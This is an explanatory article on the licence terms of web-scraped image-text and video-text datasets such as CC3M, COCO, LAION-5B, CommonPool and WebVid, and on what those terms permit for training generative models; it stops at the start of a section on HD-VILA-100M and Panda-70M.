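# Licence terms of web-scraped image-text and video-text datasets, and what they permit for training generative models

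## What a web-scraped dataset contains and who owns each part

A web-scraped image-text dataset is a large collection of pictures and descriptions that researchers or companies gather automatically from public web pages. A video-text dataset contains video clips and descriptions gathered in the same way. Developers use both kinds to train generative models, which produce new images or videos from written prompts. The best-known datasets include Google's Conceptual Captions (published in 2018 and often called CC3M), COCO, LAION-5B, CommonPool and the video collection WebVid.

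Each web-scraped dataset comes with a licence or a set of conditions from its publisher, but the publisher usually does not own the pictures. Those belong to photographers, illustrators, agencies and companies, and other people may have rights in the captions or in the collection as a whole. What a dataset's terms can permit depends on who holds each of these rights.

### Image-text pairs and why models need so many

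An image-text pair is one picture plus a phrase or sentence that describes it. In CC3M and similar datasets, the phrase comes from alt-text, the description a web page attaches to an image, which software can read aloud to blind visitors. For COCO, paid annotators instead wrote five captions for each of its roughly 120,000 images, according to Google's documentation for Conceptual Captions.

The pairing teaches a model which words go with which shapes, colours and arrangements. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output, and they start out random. During training, software feeds the model a captioned picture, measures how far its output is from the correct answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. One captioned photograph of a heron hardly helps, because nothing in it separates the bird from the water, the light or the camera angle,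 so the model needs thousands of photographs of herons in different surroundings. A general-purpose model needs similar breadth for everything a user might request.

The developer of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, told the U.S. Copyright Office that it had trained the model on a filtered set of two billion image-caption pairs (*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, 2025). A smaller dataset may be enough. Researchers at Cornell trained CommonCanvas on about 70 million images under Creative Commons licences, less than 3% of the data behind Stable Diffusion 2, and reported comparable performance. Even 70 million images are far too many for anyone to get permission by writing to each owner.

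The Office's report is the fullest official account of where copying happens in training, but it has limited legal force. The Office issued it in May 2025 as a pre-publication version. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) was still awaiting formal publication after a Supreme Court order of June 30, 2026, and noted that even a final version would not bind the courts.

### From a photographer's page to a dataset index

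Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a heron and posts it on her own website. She owns the copyright from the moment she takes the picture, unless she took it as an employee or signed her rights away. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, an audit of CommonPool, that United States law protects an original work automatically once its maker has fixed it in tangible form. A copyright notice is optional and mainly makes it harder for an infringer to plead ignorance.

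Reyl gives the picture the alt-text "Grey heron on the roof of a narrowboat in Leeds". Later, Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages, saves a copy of her page. Someone compiling a dataset then searches the archive for image tags and extracts the address of the image file and the alt-text from each. Lee and colleagues point out that the extraction ignores the address of the page where the image appeared. Anything Reyl wrote elsewhere on that page about the use of her pictures is also lost at this step.

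The compiler then filters the data, which requires the pictures as well as the text. *Conceptual Captions* (Sharma and Soricut, 2018) describes software that discarded unsuitable images, removed captions with poor grammar or hashtags, and checked that the words matched what an image classifier detected. The software also replaced proper names with general terms and deleted place names, so that "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" became "Crowd at a concert". Reyl's alt-text would probably become something like "heron on the roof of a boat". Google kept around 3.3 million pairs for the dataset, from more than five billion candidate images on about a billion web pages.

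The published result is a plain text table with a caption in one column and an image address in the other. This kind of file is called a dataset index, and it holds no images. Reyl's photograph is still on her own server, and one line of the index points to it.

LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, relies heavily on this distinction. Its *Questions, answered* page calls the datasets "simply indexes to the internet" and tells people who want a picture taken out that there is nothing to remove, since LAION stores no originals. But according to the same page, LAION did download the pictures to compute how well each one matched its text, and then discarded them. An index without images can therefore still be the product of copying on a very large scale. In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, if that kind of copying was infringement, deleting the data later does not change that.

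The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures. According to the law firm Freshfields, LAION downloaded the picture from an agency's website, checked it against its description, and added the link and description to an index of almost six billion entries. The agency's site prohibited automated downloading. The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg treated the download as a reproduction but held that an exception in German copyright law covered it, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which will consider whether reproducing a photograph while creating a training dataset infringes copyright, according to the court's announcement, reprinted in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) by CEPIC, the picture agencies' association. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026)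 gives December 17, 2026 as the date of the decision. The question before the court concerns the dataset's compiler, but a company that later trains a model from the index makes its own copies.

### Rights in the captions, the collection and the website

Whoever wrote Reyl's alt-text may have a separate copyright in it, but such claims are usually weak. United States law does not protect short phrases, whereas the European Court of Justice held in 2009 that even an eleven-word extract can qualify if it expresses its author's own intellectual creation. Captions in the Conceptual Captions training set average 10.3 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), so a few might pass the European test, but a plain description of a bird on a boat probably would not. Copyright in the captions is even less clear because Google used software to rewrite the alt-text.

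Annotations are the captions, labels and outlines that a dataset's makers add themselves. The annotators may own these at first, but paid annotators usually sign their rights over to whoever commissioned the work. A dataset's publisher therefore has a stronger legal basis for licensing the annotations than the pictures.

The compiler may also hold a right in the collection as a whole. In the United States, a compiler owns at most an original selection or arrangement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about telephone directories, that effort alone earns no copyright. Under the European Union's database right, which dates from 1996, anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can forbid others to extract or reuse a substantial part for fifteen years. Only makers based in Europe qualify, so LAION could plausibly claim the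 right for its index, but an American university could not. A European picture agency could also claim the right against compilers who scrape its online library. Under either legal system, a right in the collection gives the compiler no right in Reyl's photograph.

A single licence label on a dataset can obscure the fact that it may not cover every part. In *Suggestion*, a post on the dataset-sharing platform Hugging Face, adamhrv complained that researchers were misreading the "CC-BY-4.0" tag on a LAION dataset, which applied to a list of web addresses and not to the images themselves.

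Websites also set terms of service. If Reyl had posted her heron on Flickr or with a stock agency, that site's terms would govern what its visitors may do there, even though the site would not normally own the photograph. Lee and colleagues hold that anyone who downloads images through an index is responsible for following these terms. The terms can be hard to find because many image addresses lead to a storage or delivery company instead of the site that displayed the picture. A downloader could not learn what Reyl allows from the terms of Amazon's storage service, for example. Among entries from the fifty most common hosts in the English-language sample that Lee and colleagues examined, 27.1% came from content delivery networks and 18.6% from website hosting services.

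Owners can be just as hard to identify. Schultz, in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, searched a 40-million-image subset of LAION's data for the word "copyright" and found a good deal of misinformation. One entry credits McGill University with the copyright in an 1806 portrait of Napoleon. The portrait is almost certainly in the public domain, and an exact scan of such a work creates no new copyright. Another entry lists Ticketmaster as the owner of a famous album cover that belongs to the photographer. Lee and colleagues gave up on tracing true ownership and treated whoever had placed an image on a web page as its owner, assuming that this person had respected the copyright.

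### What happens to the photograph in training

A company that wants to train on the heron has to download the picture itself, using the link in the index. LAION recommends img2dataset for this, and LAION's *Open by default* gives the tool's purpose as "Download, resize, and package images". Some links no longer work. When Lee and colleagues audited CommonPool's smallest release, 9.8 million of its 12.8 million entries led to a downloadable image. A working link may also lead to a different picture from the one the compiler checked.

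The table follows Reyl's photograph from download to output. Its last column draws mainly on the analysis of the U.S. Copyright Office.

| Act | What happens to the heron photograph | Does this copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading | Software follows the address and saves the file on the company's disk | Yes |
| Resizing and converting | Software saves a smaller version in another format | Yes, and it may also count as an adaptation |
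| Loading in batches | Software moves the file to fast storage, then into working memory with other examples | Yes on storage; in memory it depends on how long the data stay there |
| Encoding | Software turns the picture into a compact set of numbers | Probably, if software can rebuild the picture from them |
| Updating the weights | Software adjusts the model's numbers to reduce its error | Only if the model memorises the picture |
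| Generating | The model produces an image from a user's prompt | Only if the output closely resembles the photograph |

The first rows are the least controversial. Most commenters to the Copyright Office accepted, or did not dispute, that collecting and preparing data involves reproduction. It is less clear whether loading data into working memory makes a copy. One American appeals court found that loading software into memory long enough for a technician to use it did, while another found that holding a video stream for no more than 1.2 seconds did not. The question may matter little in practice, because a company that trains on the heron has already saved it to disk at least once.

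Many image generators first compress each picture into numbers from which a decoder can restore something very close to the original. The Copyright Office compares model weights that retain a work to a JPEG file, which is a copy even though it stores the picture as numbers. The comparison fits these compressed pictures at least as well. It doesn't fit the scores that LAION computed to match images with text, because nobody could reconstruct a picture from them.

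The main dispute begins when training updates the model's weights. In a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, software adds random noise to the picture and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The size of the error determines how the weights change. Each picture slightly shifts a very large set of numbers, which millions of other pictures also shift. Usually nobody can recover the photograph from the weights, but researchers who entered the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into an image generator got back a near-identical copy of a portrait from its training data. The Office concludes that weights contain a copy where the model has memorised substantial protected expression, and otherwise do not. A Munich court reached a similar result for song lyrics in a language model (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), and it treated building the training data and the training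 itself as legally separate acts.

### Licence, contract and exception

A company that makes these copies can point to three kinds of legal justification, which people often run together.

A licence is permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. Only the owner, or someone acting with the owner's authority, can give it, so LAION cannot license Reyl's heron image. Reyl can license it on whatever conditions she likes, and a company that copies it outside those conditions infringes her copyright.

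A contract binds only those who agree to it. If an agency's website requires visitors to accept its terms before they download, a company that accepts and then breaks them is liable to the agency, whoever owns the pictures. A second company that obtains the files from the first has made no agreement with the agency, but it must still respect the photographer's copyright, which applies to everyone. A dataset's terms can be both a licence and a contract, for instance when a researcher must accept conditions before receiving the file.

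An exception is a rule of copyright law that makes permission unnecessary. Examples include fair use in the United States and the European rules on text and data mining (copying for automated analysis). Where an exception applies, the company does not need Reyl's licence, so her licence conditions do not restrict the use. But some exceptions have their own conditions, and lawyers disagree about how far a website can prohibit by contract what an exception allows.

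Many datasets, and many of the photographs they point to, carry Creative Commons licences. These are standard public licences built from four conditions:

- **Attribution (BY):** users must credit the creator.
- **Non-commercial (NC):** users may not aim at commercial gain.
- **Share-alike (SA):** users who share an adapted version must put it under the same or a compatible licence.
- **No derivatives (ND):** users may not share adapted versions.

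Reyl's heron photograph might carry a non-commercial licence on her own page, while the index that links to it carries an attribution licence that allows commercial use. A company that uses the index to train a commercial model has followed the compiler's terms but exceeded the photographer's, and it may argue that a legal exception frees it from both. People disagree about which of these, the two licences or the exception, determines whether the company may train its model.

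## The terms of the image datasets: CC3M, CC12M, COCO, LAION-5B and CommonPool

The publishers of all five datasets allow commercial use of the material their terms cover, which is an index for CC3M, CC12M, LAION-5B and CommonPool, and the annotations for COCO. None of them grants any rights to the images. Most of the terms are only a few sentences long. The strongest statements about who should use the data are often in a research paper or an announcement instead, and it is not always clear whether the makers meant them as conditions or advice.

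### CC3M and CC12M

The "CC" in CC3M stands for Conceptual Captions and the "3M" for three million. Neither CC3M nor its larger successor, CC12M, carries a Creative Commons licence. The initials are easy to misread because COCO, LAION-5B and CommonPool all use Creative Commons licences, and because Common Crawl has the same initials. Hugging Face's loading script for CC3M lists the home page of CC-100, an unrelated collection of text from Common Crawl. Sharma and Soricut may have added to the confusion by illustrating Google's announcement of CC3M with images under a Creative Commons attribution licence, which applied only to those images.

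Google released CC3M in 2018 as two text files, one with 3,318,333 image-text pairs for training and one with 15,840 for validation. Sharma and Soricut held back about 12,500 more pairs for a competition. According to Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, the filter on caption text let through 3% of the candidates that reached it. Google later used its image-recognition service to label about two million of the training images.

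The terms are three sentences long, and Hugging Face reproduces them beside a copy of the dataset. Anyone may use the dataset freely "for any purpose". Acknowledgement of Google as the source "would be appreciated" but is not required. Google supplies the dataset "as is", without any warranty, and disclaims liability for all damages from its use.

The permission to use the dataset for "any purpose" covers the text files, because Sharma and Soricut define the dataset as pairs of image addresses and captions. A company may build a commercial product on those files without mentioning Google. The terms do not mention the pictures themselves. If Reyl's heron photograph is in CC3M, anyone may use the line that points to it, but no one has yet given permission to use the photograph. Because Google gives no warranty, a company that Reyl sued for copying her picture probably could not get compensation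 from Google.

Google may have little copyright in the files. United States copyright protects only what a human author created, and here software chose the pairs and rewrote the captions. The engineers who designed the filters might claim the selection as their own original work, but the machine-generated labels probably have no copyright. Using the files without Google's permission might therefore infringe nothing, and the terms are useful mainly as an assurance that Google will not object.

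Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues loosened CC3M's filters to produce CC12M, a larger dataset described in *Conceptual 12M* (2021). It has 12,423,374 pairs, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Conceptual 12M*, and users again receive a text file of image URLs and captions. The licence text that Hugging Face reproduces for CC12M is identical to CC3M's.

CC12M's captions, unlike CC3M's rewritten ones, are almost unedited alt-text. Google's team changed only people's names, which they replaced with a placeholder in about a quarter of the captions. Most captions are therefore still the words of whoever wrote the original web page. Google has even less claim to them than to CC3M's captions, so its permission to use them "for any purpose" gives a user less than it does for CC3M.

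Google is more explicit about the images in CC12M, though not in the licence. On its project page, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms as *Conceptual 12M*, Google says it owns none of the images and so "cannot legally provide them". It adds that owners can delete their images at any time, so some will be lost. CC3M loses images in the same way. By December 2021, someone downloading its training images could retrieve only 2,905,954 of them, or 88%. Hugging Face hosts the resulting copy, which contains the images themselves and repeats Google's permission alongside them.

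### COCO

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is older and was built very differently, with annotators writing the captions and outlining objects in the pictures. Tsung-Yi Lin and seven colleagues introduced it in 2014 under the title *Microsoft COCO*, and the COCO Consortium now publishes it. Harvey and LaPlace (2021) put its size at 328,000 images and trace its photographs of people to Flickr. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MSCOCO* lists 1.5 million outlined objects and more than 200,000 labelled images. Google's figure of roughly 120,000 captioned images corresponds to the training and validation parts.

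COCO is the only one of the five datasets whose publisher supplies the images. The annotation file gives two URLs for each image, one on Flickr and one on COCO's server, so a user can download the whole collection without visiting Flickr.

The COCO consortium's terms, which the dataset card reproduces in full, deal separately with annotations, images and software. The annotations and the COCO website belong to the consortium, which licenses them under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons attribution licence. Anyone may copy, adapt and share the material, including for profit, but whoever shares it must name the licensor, link to the licence and indicate any changes. The consortium's licence therefore allows a company to train a commercial model on COCO's captions.

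The consortium states that it does not own the copyright in the images. It requires users to follow Flickr's terms of use and to accept full responsibility for what they do with the dataset, including any copies they make of copyrighted images. Flickr's terms are not very helpful here, because permission to copy a photograph comes from the photographer, who chooses a licence for each picture. The images section of the consortium's terms does not mention these licences.

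The clause on responsibility also applies only between the consortium and the user. It can, for example, prevent the user from blaming the consortium for a lawsuit. The photographers never agreed to it, so they can still enforce their rights against either party.

The software section follows a common open-source pattern. Users may redistribute the code, commercially or otherwise, if they keep the copyright notice and do not use the consortium's name to promote their products. The section ends with a disclaimer of warranties that covers both "software and annotations". Users therefore bear the risk of relying on mistakes in the annotation file, which contains some legally important information.

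### The licence field for each COCO image

COCO's annotation file records a licence for every photograph. Each image's "license" field contains a number, and a list in the same file shows which licence each number stands for. The table shows the eight values as numbered in a copy on Hugging Face. COCO's original file instead numbers them from 1 to 8, so anyone filtering by number should check which version they have.

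| Number in this copy | Value | Commercial use under the photographer's terms | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike | No | Credit; adapted versions under the same licence |
| 1 | Attribution-NonCommercial | No | Credit |
| 2 | Attribution-NonCommercial-NoDerivs | No | Credit; no sharing of adapted versions |
| 3 | Attribution | Yes | Credit |
| 4 | Attribution-ShareAlike | Yes | Credit; adapted versions under the same licence |
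| 5 | Attribution-NoDerivs | Yes | Credit; no sharing of adapted versions |
| 6 | No known copyright restrictions | Probably, but this is a statement of belief and grants nothing | None |
| 7 | United States Government Work | Yes, within the United States | None |

Three of the eight values rule out commercial use. One photograph with such a value appears in a subset of COCO that contains only pictures of cars, also on Hugging Face. Its record looks like this:

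| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| File name | COCO_train2014_000000392136.jpg |
| Height and width | 347 by 500 pixels |
| Date captured | 2013-11-14 16:54:17 |
| License | 1, Attribution-NonCommercial License |
| COCO address | A copy on COCO's own server |
| Flickr address | The file on Flickr's image server, photo number 2165411619 |
| Objects | Boxes around two small cars |

A company that trains a commercial model on this entry has the consortium's permission to use the boxes and any captions, but the photograph's public licence excludes commercial use. To use the photograph, the company needs either the photographer's permission or a legal exception. The photograph in another record from the same subset, also on Hugging Face, carries an Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which allows commercial use.

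The record has no field for the photographer's name, although all six Creative Commons licences on the list require credit. To find the name, a user would have to look up the photo number on Flickr. This takes a minute for one picture but would be a substantial project for 328,000, and some of the pages will no longer exist because the photographers have closed their accounts.

The field may also contain errors. The capture date above is probably the day the COCO team collected the photograph, in which case the licence is the one Flickr displayed at the time. A Flickr user can apply a Creative Commons licence to someone else's picture, and that licence is invalid. If the field counts as an annotation, the consortium does not guarantee the entry, because its disclaimer covers annotations. Even so, COCO's users can remove the pictures marked non-commercial, whereas LAION-5B and CommonPool have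 no comparable field.

### LAION-5B and its successor

LAION announced its dataset in March 2022. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) gives the size as 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.3 billion of them with English captions. LAION started with more than 50 billion candidates from Common Crawl and discarded about 90% of them because they scored low on CLIP, the model it used to match pictures with text.

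Users receive the index as Parquet files, a format for large tables. The columns hold each image's address, caption, width, height and CLIP score, and, for part of the dataset, the language. Two more columns give the estimated probabilities that the image is unsafe and that it has a watermark. By LAION's count, 6.1% of the English-language images have a watermark, or about 140 million. LAION included the watermark column because watermarks cause problems when developers train image generators. The column is also a rough guide to images whose owners want payment, since stock agencies often put watermarks on previews of pictures they sell.

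In the announcement's licence section, LAION releases the Parquet files under CC BY 4.0 and states that "The images are under their copyright." Beaumont writes that the licence "poses no particular restriction", but it does require users to give credit. LAION also released embeddings, the lists of numbers that CLIP computes from each picture. The licence section mentions only the Parquet files, so the terms for the embeddings are uncertain.

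The paper *LAION-5B* comes with a datasheet, a standard questionnaire in which researchers document a dataset. In it, LAION claims ownership of the metadata but disclaims copyright in "the images or text". That text includes the captions, which are a column in the files that LAION licenses under CC BY 4.0. The licence covers only rights that the licensor has authority to license. For LAION, these may include the European database right in the collection, which this version of the licence also covers, and perhaps some rights in the selection. The licence therefore does not cover the captions, even though they are in the licensed files.

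LAION also made statements of varying strength about how the dataset should be used. In the announcement, LAION recommends it for research and advises against using it for "ready-to-go industrial products". In the datasheet, LAION authorises it for "purely academic endeavors" and strongly advises against using it in end products. In another answer, LAION says that models using the dataset "as is" should "under no circumstance" be put into production. LAION also objects to military and surveillance uses.

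LAION gives bias and safety as its reasons, not copyright. The dataset reproduces stereotypes from the web and contains disturbing material, and LAION considered it irresponsible to build products on such data without further work. Because the warning is about using the dataset "as is", companies that filter the data could argue that it covers only the raw collection. Stable Diffusion's developer, for example, trained on a filtered subset. However, the advice against end products has no such qualification.

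Probably none of this limits the licence. CC BY 4.0 gives its permission to everyone, and its text treats any arrangement outside it as separate from the licence. LAION's answer to the datasheet's question about the licence is just "CC-BY-4.0". LAION would have difficulty enforcing a research-only rule against someone who relied on the published licence, though the word "authorize" sounds like a condition and a company's lawyer might prefer not to ignore it. The German lawsuit over the dataset concerns LAION's own copying of a photograph, so it doesn't test this point.

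Companies have not treated the advice as binding. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, was one of the dataset's sponsors, so there was commercial interest in it from the start.

LAION no longer distributes the original LAION-5B, which it withdrew in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 it released a cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs (LAION, 2024). LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, and many more entries that its filters flagged as risky.

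Re-LAION-5B, which replaced LAION-5B, has a different licence, Apache 2.0, which is normally used for software. Like CC BY, it allows commercial use, and anyone who redistributes the material must keep the existing notices and include a copy of the licence. But to download the main versions from Hugging Face, users must state their affiliation and consent to using the data for research purposes.

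That consent could amount to a contract, which the public statements about the first version did not, but its scope is unclear. LAION describes it as consent to using, for research purposes, data that may contain explicit and upsetting content. This could be a promise to use the data only for research, or mainly an acknowledgement of what the files contain. A strict promise would be hard to reconcile with Apache 2.0, which allows the first recipient to pass the index on to a company that has promised nothing. LAION also notes in the release announcement that industry often trains models on open datasets of this kind.

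### CommonPool

CommonPool is the largest of the five, with 12.8 billion image-text pairs. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for a competition in which participants try to select the best training set from the same data. The team included researchers from universities, LAION, Apple, Google and Stability AI, and Stability AI provided the computing power.

CommonPool's creators found about 88 billion possible image-text pairs in Common Crawl's archives from 2014 to 2022. They tried to download roughly 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. They then removed sexual and toxic content and near-copies of the images in their test sets, and sampled the final dataset at random from the rest. Users receive an index of URLs, captions, image sizes, CLIP scores and embeddings. The index also has a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file, which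 lets users detect whether the image at a URL has changed.

Users download the images with a program that the team supplies. It blurs the faces it detects by default, but Hong and colleagues point out that users can switch this off. They also question part of what Gadre and colleagues say about consent, namely that their collection respected robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated visitors may fetch from a website. According to a developer of the download tool, the current version does not check these site-wide files and follows only instructions attached to individual images.

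DataComp publishes the CommonPool index on Hugging Face with a short statement of terms. The addresses, captions and metadata are under CC BY 4.0, while the images are "under their own copyrights". Users download content through the index at their own risk, subject to any terms of service or copyright limits attached to it, and assume all liabilities connected with downloading and storing the images.

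CommonPool's terms state more openly than Google's or LAION's that other people's conditions may apply to the images. But users cannot find out from the index what those conditions are, because it records neither a licence nor the page on which a picture appeared. The datasheet has a standard question about whether third parties have placed restrictions on the data, and Gadre and colleagues reply only that they "do not copyright samples in the dataset". LAION had answered the same question by describing its own rights. An accurate answer would have been that many owners have restricted the use of their pictures and that nobody has compiled those restrictions.

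CommonPool's curators discourage using it in commercial products. Hong and colleagues write that the curators do not condone using CommonPool to train deployed models, but in the datasheet "do not condone" refers to surveillance and military applications. The wording on deployment in general is harsher. Gadre and colleagues describe building software on CommonPool, especially widely distributed products, as "incredibly irresponsible". They call the dataset a research artifact for academic exploration and state that neither CommonPool nor its derivatives are intended for finished products. Because this includes derivatives, filtering the data first would not satisfy the curators, a possibility that LAION's phrase "as is" had left open.

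As with LAION-5B, the objection is to bias in the data, not to generative models as such. The datasheet lists image generation among CommonPool's possible uses.

None of this appears as a restriction in the licence. Hong and colleagues correctly conclude that CC BY 4.0 "does not prohibit anyone" from using the index commercially. If the curators had wanted their position to have legal force, they could have chosen a non-commercial licence for the index. That would have given them a claim against a company that copied the index for profit, to the extent that they own rights in it. It would not have given them control over the pictures, which a company could collect from Common Crawl by repeating the same steps.

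It is hard to tell how many people have followed the curators' advice, because most developers of commercial models do not disclose their training data. Hugging Face had counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets when Hong and colleagues wrote their audit, including half a million in October 2024. Some users who posted questions on the project's page said they were downloading the data for a company, but not whether it was for research or for a product.

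The table sets out the terms of each dataset, with the two versions of LAION-5B listed separately.

| Dataset | What the terms cover | Commercial use of that part | Credit required | Publisher's position on the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Captions and addresses | Allowed, for any purpose | No, only "appreciated" | Not mentioned in the licence |
| CC12M | Captions and addresses | Allowed, for any purpose | No, only "appreciated" | Google does not own them and cannot legally supply them |
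| COCO | Annotations and website; software has its own terms | Allowed | Yes, when sharing the annotations | The consortium does not own them; users must follow Flickr's terms and take responsibility |
| LAION-5B (2022) | Index, to the extent that LAION owns it | Allowed by the licence, though LAION advises against products | Yes, when sharing the index | They remain under their own copyright |
| Re-LAION-5B (2024) | Index | Allowed by the licence, but download requires consent to research use | Existing notices must stay when sharing the index | LAION supplies links only |
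| CommonPool | Index and metadata | Allowed by the licence, though the curators call deployment irresponsible | Yes, when sharing the index | They remain under their own copyrights; users assume all risks |

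## The terms of the video datasets: WebVid, HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M

LAION-5B and CommonPool were released with advice to companies not to build products on the data, but under licences that allow it. WebVid's terms permitted only non-commercial research. CC3M's pictures came from many websites, whereas WebVid's clips all came from one stock-footage agency and those of HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M came from YouTube. An objection from one company can therefore affect an entire video dataset, as happened with WebVid.

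### An index of ten million stock clips

*Frozen in Time* (Bain, Nagrani and colleagues, 2021) introduced WebVid in April 2021. The paper is about video retrieval, which means finding the video that matches a written description. Earlier collections of captioned video were so noisy that a model needed a huge amount of data and computing power to learn from them. Stock-footage sites have cleaner captions because customers search for clips by description.

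WebVid's first release had 2.5 million clips, and a later one had more than ten million. Bain's team followed Google's procedure for CC3M after noticing that more than 10% of CC3M's images were thumbnails of videos. The programmer Willison (2022) quotes this passage of their paper in a blog post about the dataset.

Like CC3M, WebVid is an index in which each row gives a clip's number, address, duration and caption. One row points to an 11-second clip with the caption "Aerial shot winter forest". Another caption describes an older couple with binoculars on a sailboat and then advertises the camera and the "ultra hd resolution". However, the files at these addresses have a median resolution of 360p, well below high definition, according to *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026).

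WebVid's project page originally told people not to use the dataset unless they agreed to the conditions in a separate file, TERMS.md. The text survives in iejMac's copy, *WebVid Dataset*. In it, Bain's team disclaimed copyright in all the collected data and relied on the British exception for non-commercial research and private study. They also said, in nearly the same words that Google uses for CC12M's images, that they did not own the videos and so could not legally supply them.

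The exception covers copying the videos, and each user has to meet its conditions, so a company in California can't rely on a university in England having met them. TERMS.md could set conditions only on the list, which was all the Oxford team had contributed.

A commenter on the Hugging Face page for *Frozen in Time* reports two of the conditions in TERMS.md. One limits the licence to 12 months of non-commercial research. The other bars users from taking part in or encouraging illegal, deceptive, misleading or unethical practices, including disparagement of the content and anything else that might harm the content or the University.

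The ban on disparagement is odd because the University owns none of the content in the dataset. Taken literally, it could stop a researcher from publishing complaints about the quality of the clips, though a court would probably read it more narrowly. The ban on deception matters more for generative models, because a model trained on watermarked clips may put an agency's watermark on footage the agency never sold.

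### Make-A-Video and ModelScope

In September 2022, Meta presented Make-A-Video, a model that generates short videos from text. Meta's researchers trained it partly on WebVid and on ten million clips from HD-VILA-100M, and wrote that they had used "only public datasets". They trained the image part of the model on 2.3 billion of LAION's image-text pairs, and used the clips, without their captions, to train the model to generate motion.

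Willison loaded the WebVid index into a searchable database the same month. All 10,727,582 addresses began with the same Shutterstock prefix, although Bain's team had described scraping "the web" in the paper and "the stock footage sites" on the project's page. As far as Willison could tell, the files were the watermarked previews that Shutterstock offers free to potential buyers.

To avoid watermarks in their still images, Meta's researchers dropped any LAION image with an estimated watermark probability above 0.5. This filter would presumably have removed the Shutterstock previews in WebVid. Yet they used only WebVid to train two central parts of the video model, the decoder that generates a sequence of frames and the component that fills in further frames between them.

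Meta's researchers called the datasets public, meaning that anyone could obtain them, but this does not settle whether WebVid's terms allowed the use. The terms permitted non-commercial research, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that covers a company's research into a technology it may later sell. Meta presented Make-A-Video in a research paper, which helps its case, but the results were also useful to Meta, which has a large commercial interest in video.

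OSAI Index's *ModelScopeT2V* lists the training data for ModelScope's text-to-video model, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, as LAION-5B, WebVid and MSR-VTT, a small collection of YouTube clips. In *Change license to non commercial*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero asked the developers to change the model's licence to forbid commercial use. osanseviero wrote that WebVid's makers might have wanted to keep their data out of commercial models, and that the model would probably generate clips with a company's watermark, which could mislead customers about where the footage came from. The developers accepted the change. OSAI Index gives the model's licence as CC BY-NC-ND, which also forbids sharing adapted versions.

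Nobody had established that the law required the new licence. osanseviero presented the request as a personal belief, and neither of the two reported conditions requires a developer to put WebVid's restrictions on a trained model. The new licence restricts only the model's users and gives nothing to Shutterstock's contributors, who had not given permission for non-commercial training either.

### Shutterstock's objection

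On February 23, 2024, Bain stopped distributing WebVid's addresses and captions. The announcement on the project's page, *WebVid Dataset* (m-bain, 2021), gives a cease-and-desist request from Shutterstock as the reason. In it, Bain also put a clown emoji beside Shutterstock's name, told researchers in capital letters that they could still report results on WebVid, and hinted that copies might be available elsewhere.

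Bain did not name the legal basis of the request, and it isn't obvious, because the index holds no footage. Shutterstock might have relied on rights in the captions, on its terms for website visitors, or on the argument that publishing a list of video URLs encourages copying. Bain complied, so no court had to consider these arguments.

An audit of training data, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), marks WebVid as no longer available, which it explains is usually for legal reasons. But many people already had the file. Willison's Datasette database, *webvid*, offers the entire index as a 2.5-gigabyte download. UVA Computer Vision Lab's *webvid-10m* and TempoFunk's *webvid-10M* are copies on Hugging Face, with software licences that Bain's team did not choose. Bain's own page still links to CLIP embeddings that a volunteer computed from one frame per second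 of each clip.

Bain also wrote that people could keep using the dataset for internal non-commercial purposes. Bain's team could permit this for the list. Permission for the videos would have to come from Shutterstock or its contributors, so Bain's statement about them is only an opinion about the law. A researcher who downloads the clips today needs a copyright exception in the country where the copying takes place. The revised page no longer mentions TERMS.md or the British exception.

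### What the 12-month limit would mean

If the 12-month licence began when a user downloaded the index, a researcher who downloaded it in June 2021 had a licence until June 2022. The official files were available until February 2024, so the last licences would have ended around February 2025. On that reading, nobody can now rely on the original licence unless the University has renewed it.

Bain's announcement might count as a new permission, since Bain published the dataset and the announcement has no time limit. But the reported terms also protect the University, and it is unclear whether Bain had the authority to waive them on its behalf.

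The end of the licence does not by itself make it unlawful to keep the index, because copyright restricts copying and distribution, not possession. A contract can require users to delete their files, but the commenter reported no such clause in TERMS.md. Using the list for another training run is more legally doubtful, because it makes new copies of the list and its captions. At least 49 papers had used WebVid when the comment appeared, and a researcher whose 12 months were over would have had no permission to repeat an experiment.

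The time limit does not affect the videos themselves, because TERMS.md never licensed them. Someone who copied the clips under a copyright exception can keep using them for as long as the use meets the exception's conditions. Copying them without an exception or a licence was infringement from the start.

A developer who trained a model within the 12-month licence period is in a stronger position, because the end of a licence does not normally make earlier copying unlawful. The developer could still have a problem if the model's weights contain protected material from the dataset, or if TERMS.md restricted the later use of trained models. For most developers, the non-commercial condition is a greater risk than the time limit. A company that trained a commercial product on WebVid exceeded the licence from the start, regardless of how long the training took.

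### HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M

Microsoft Research Asia published HD-VILA-100M in 2022, and Snap later used it as the source for Panda-70M. Both are indexes of YouTube clips and are much larger than WebVid. The figures in the table come from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

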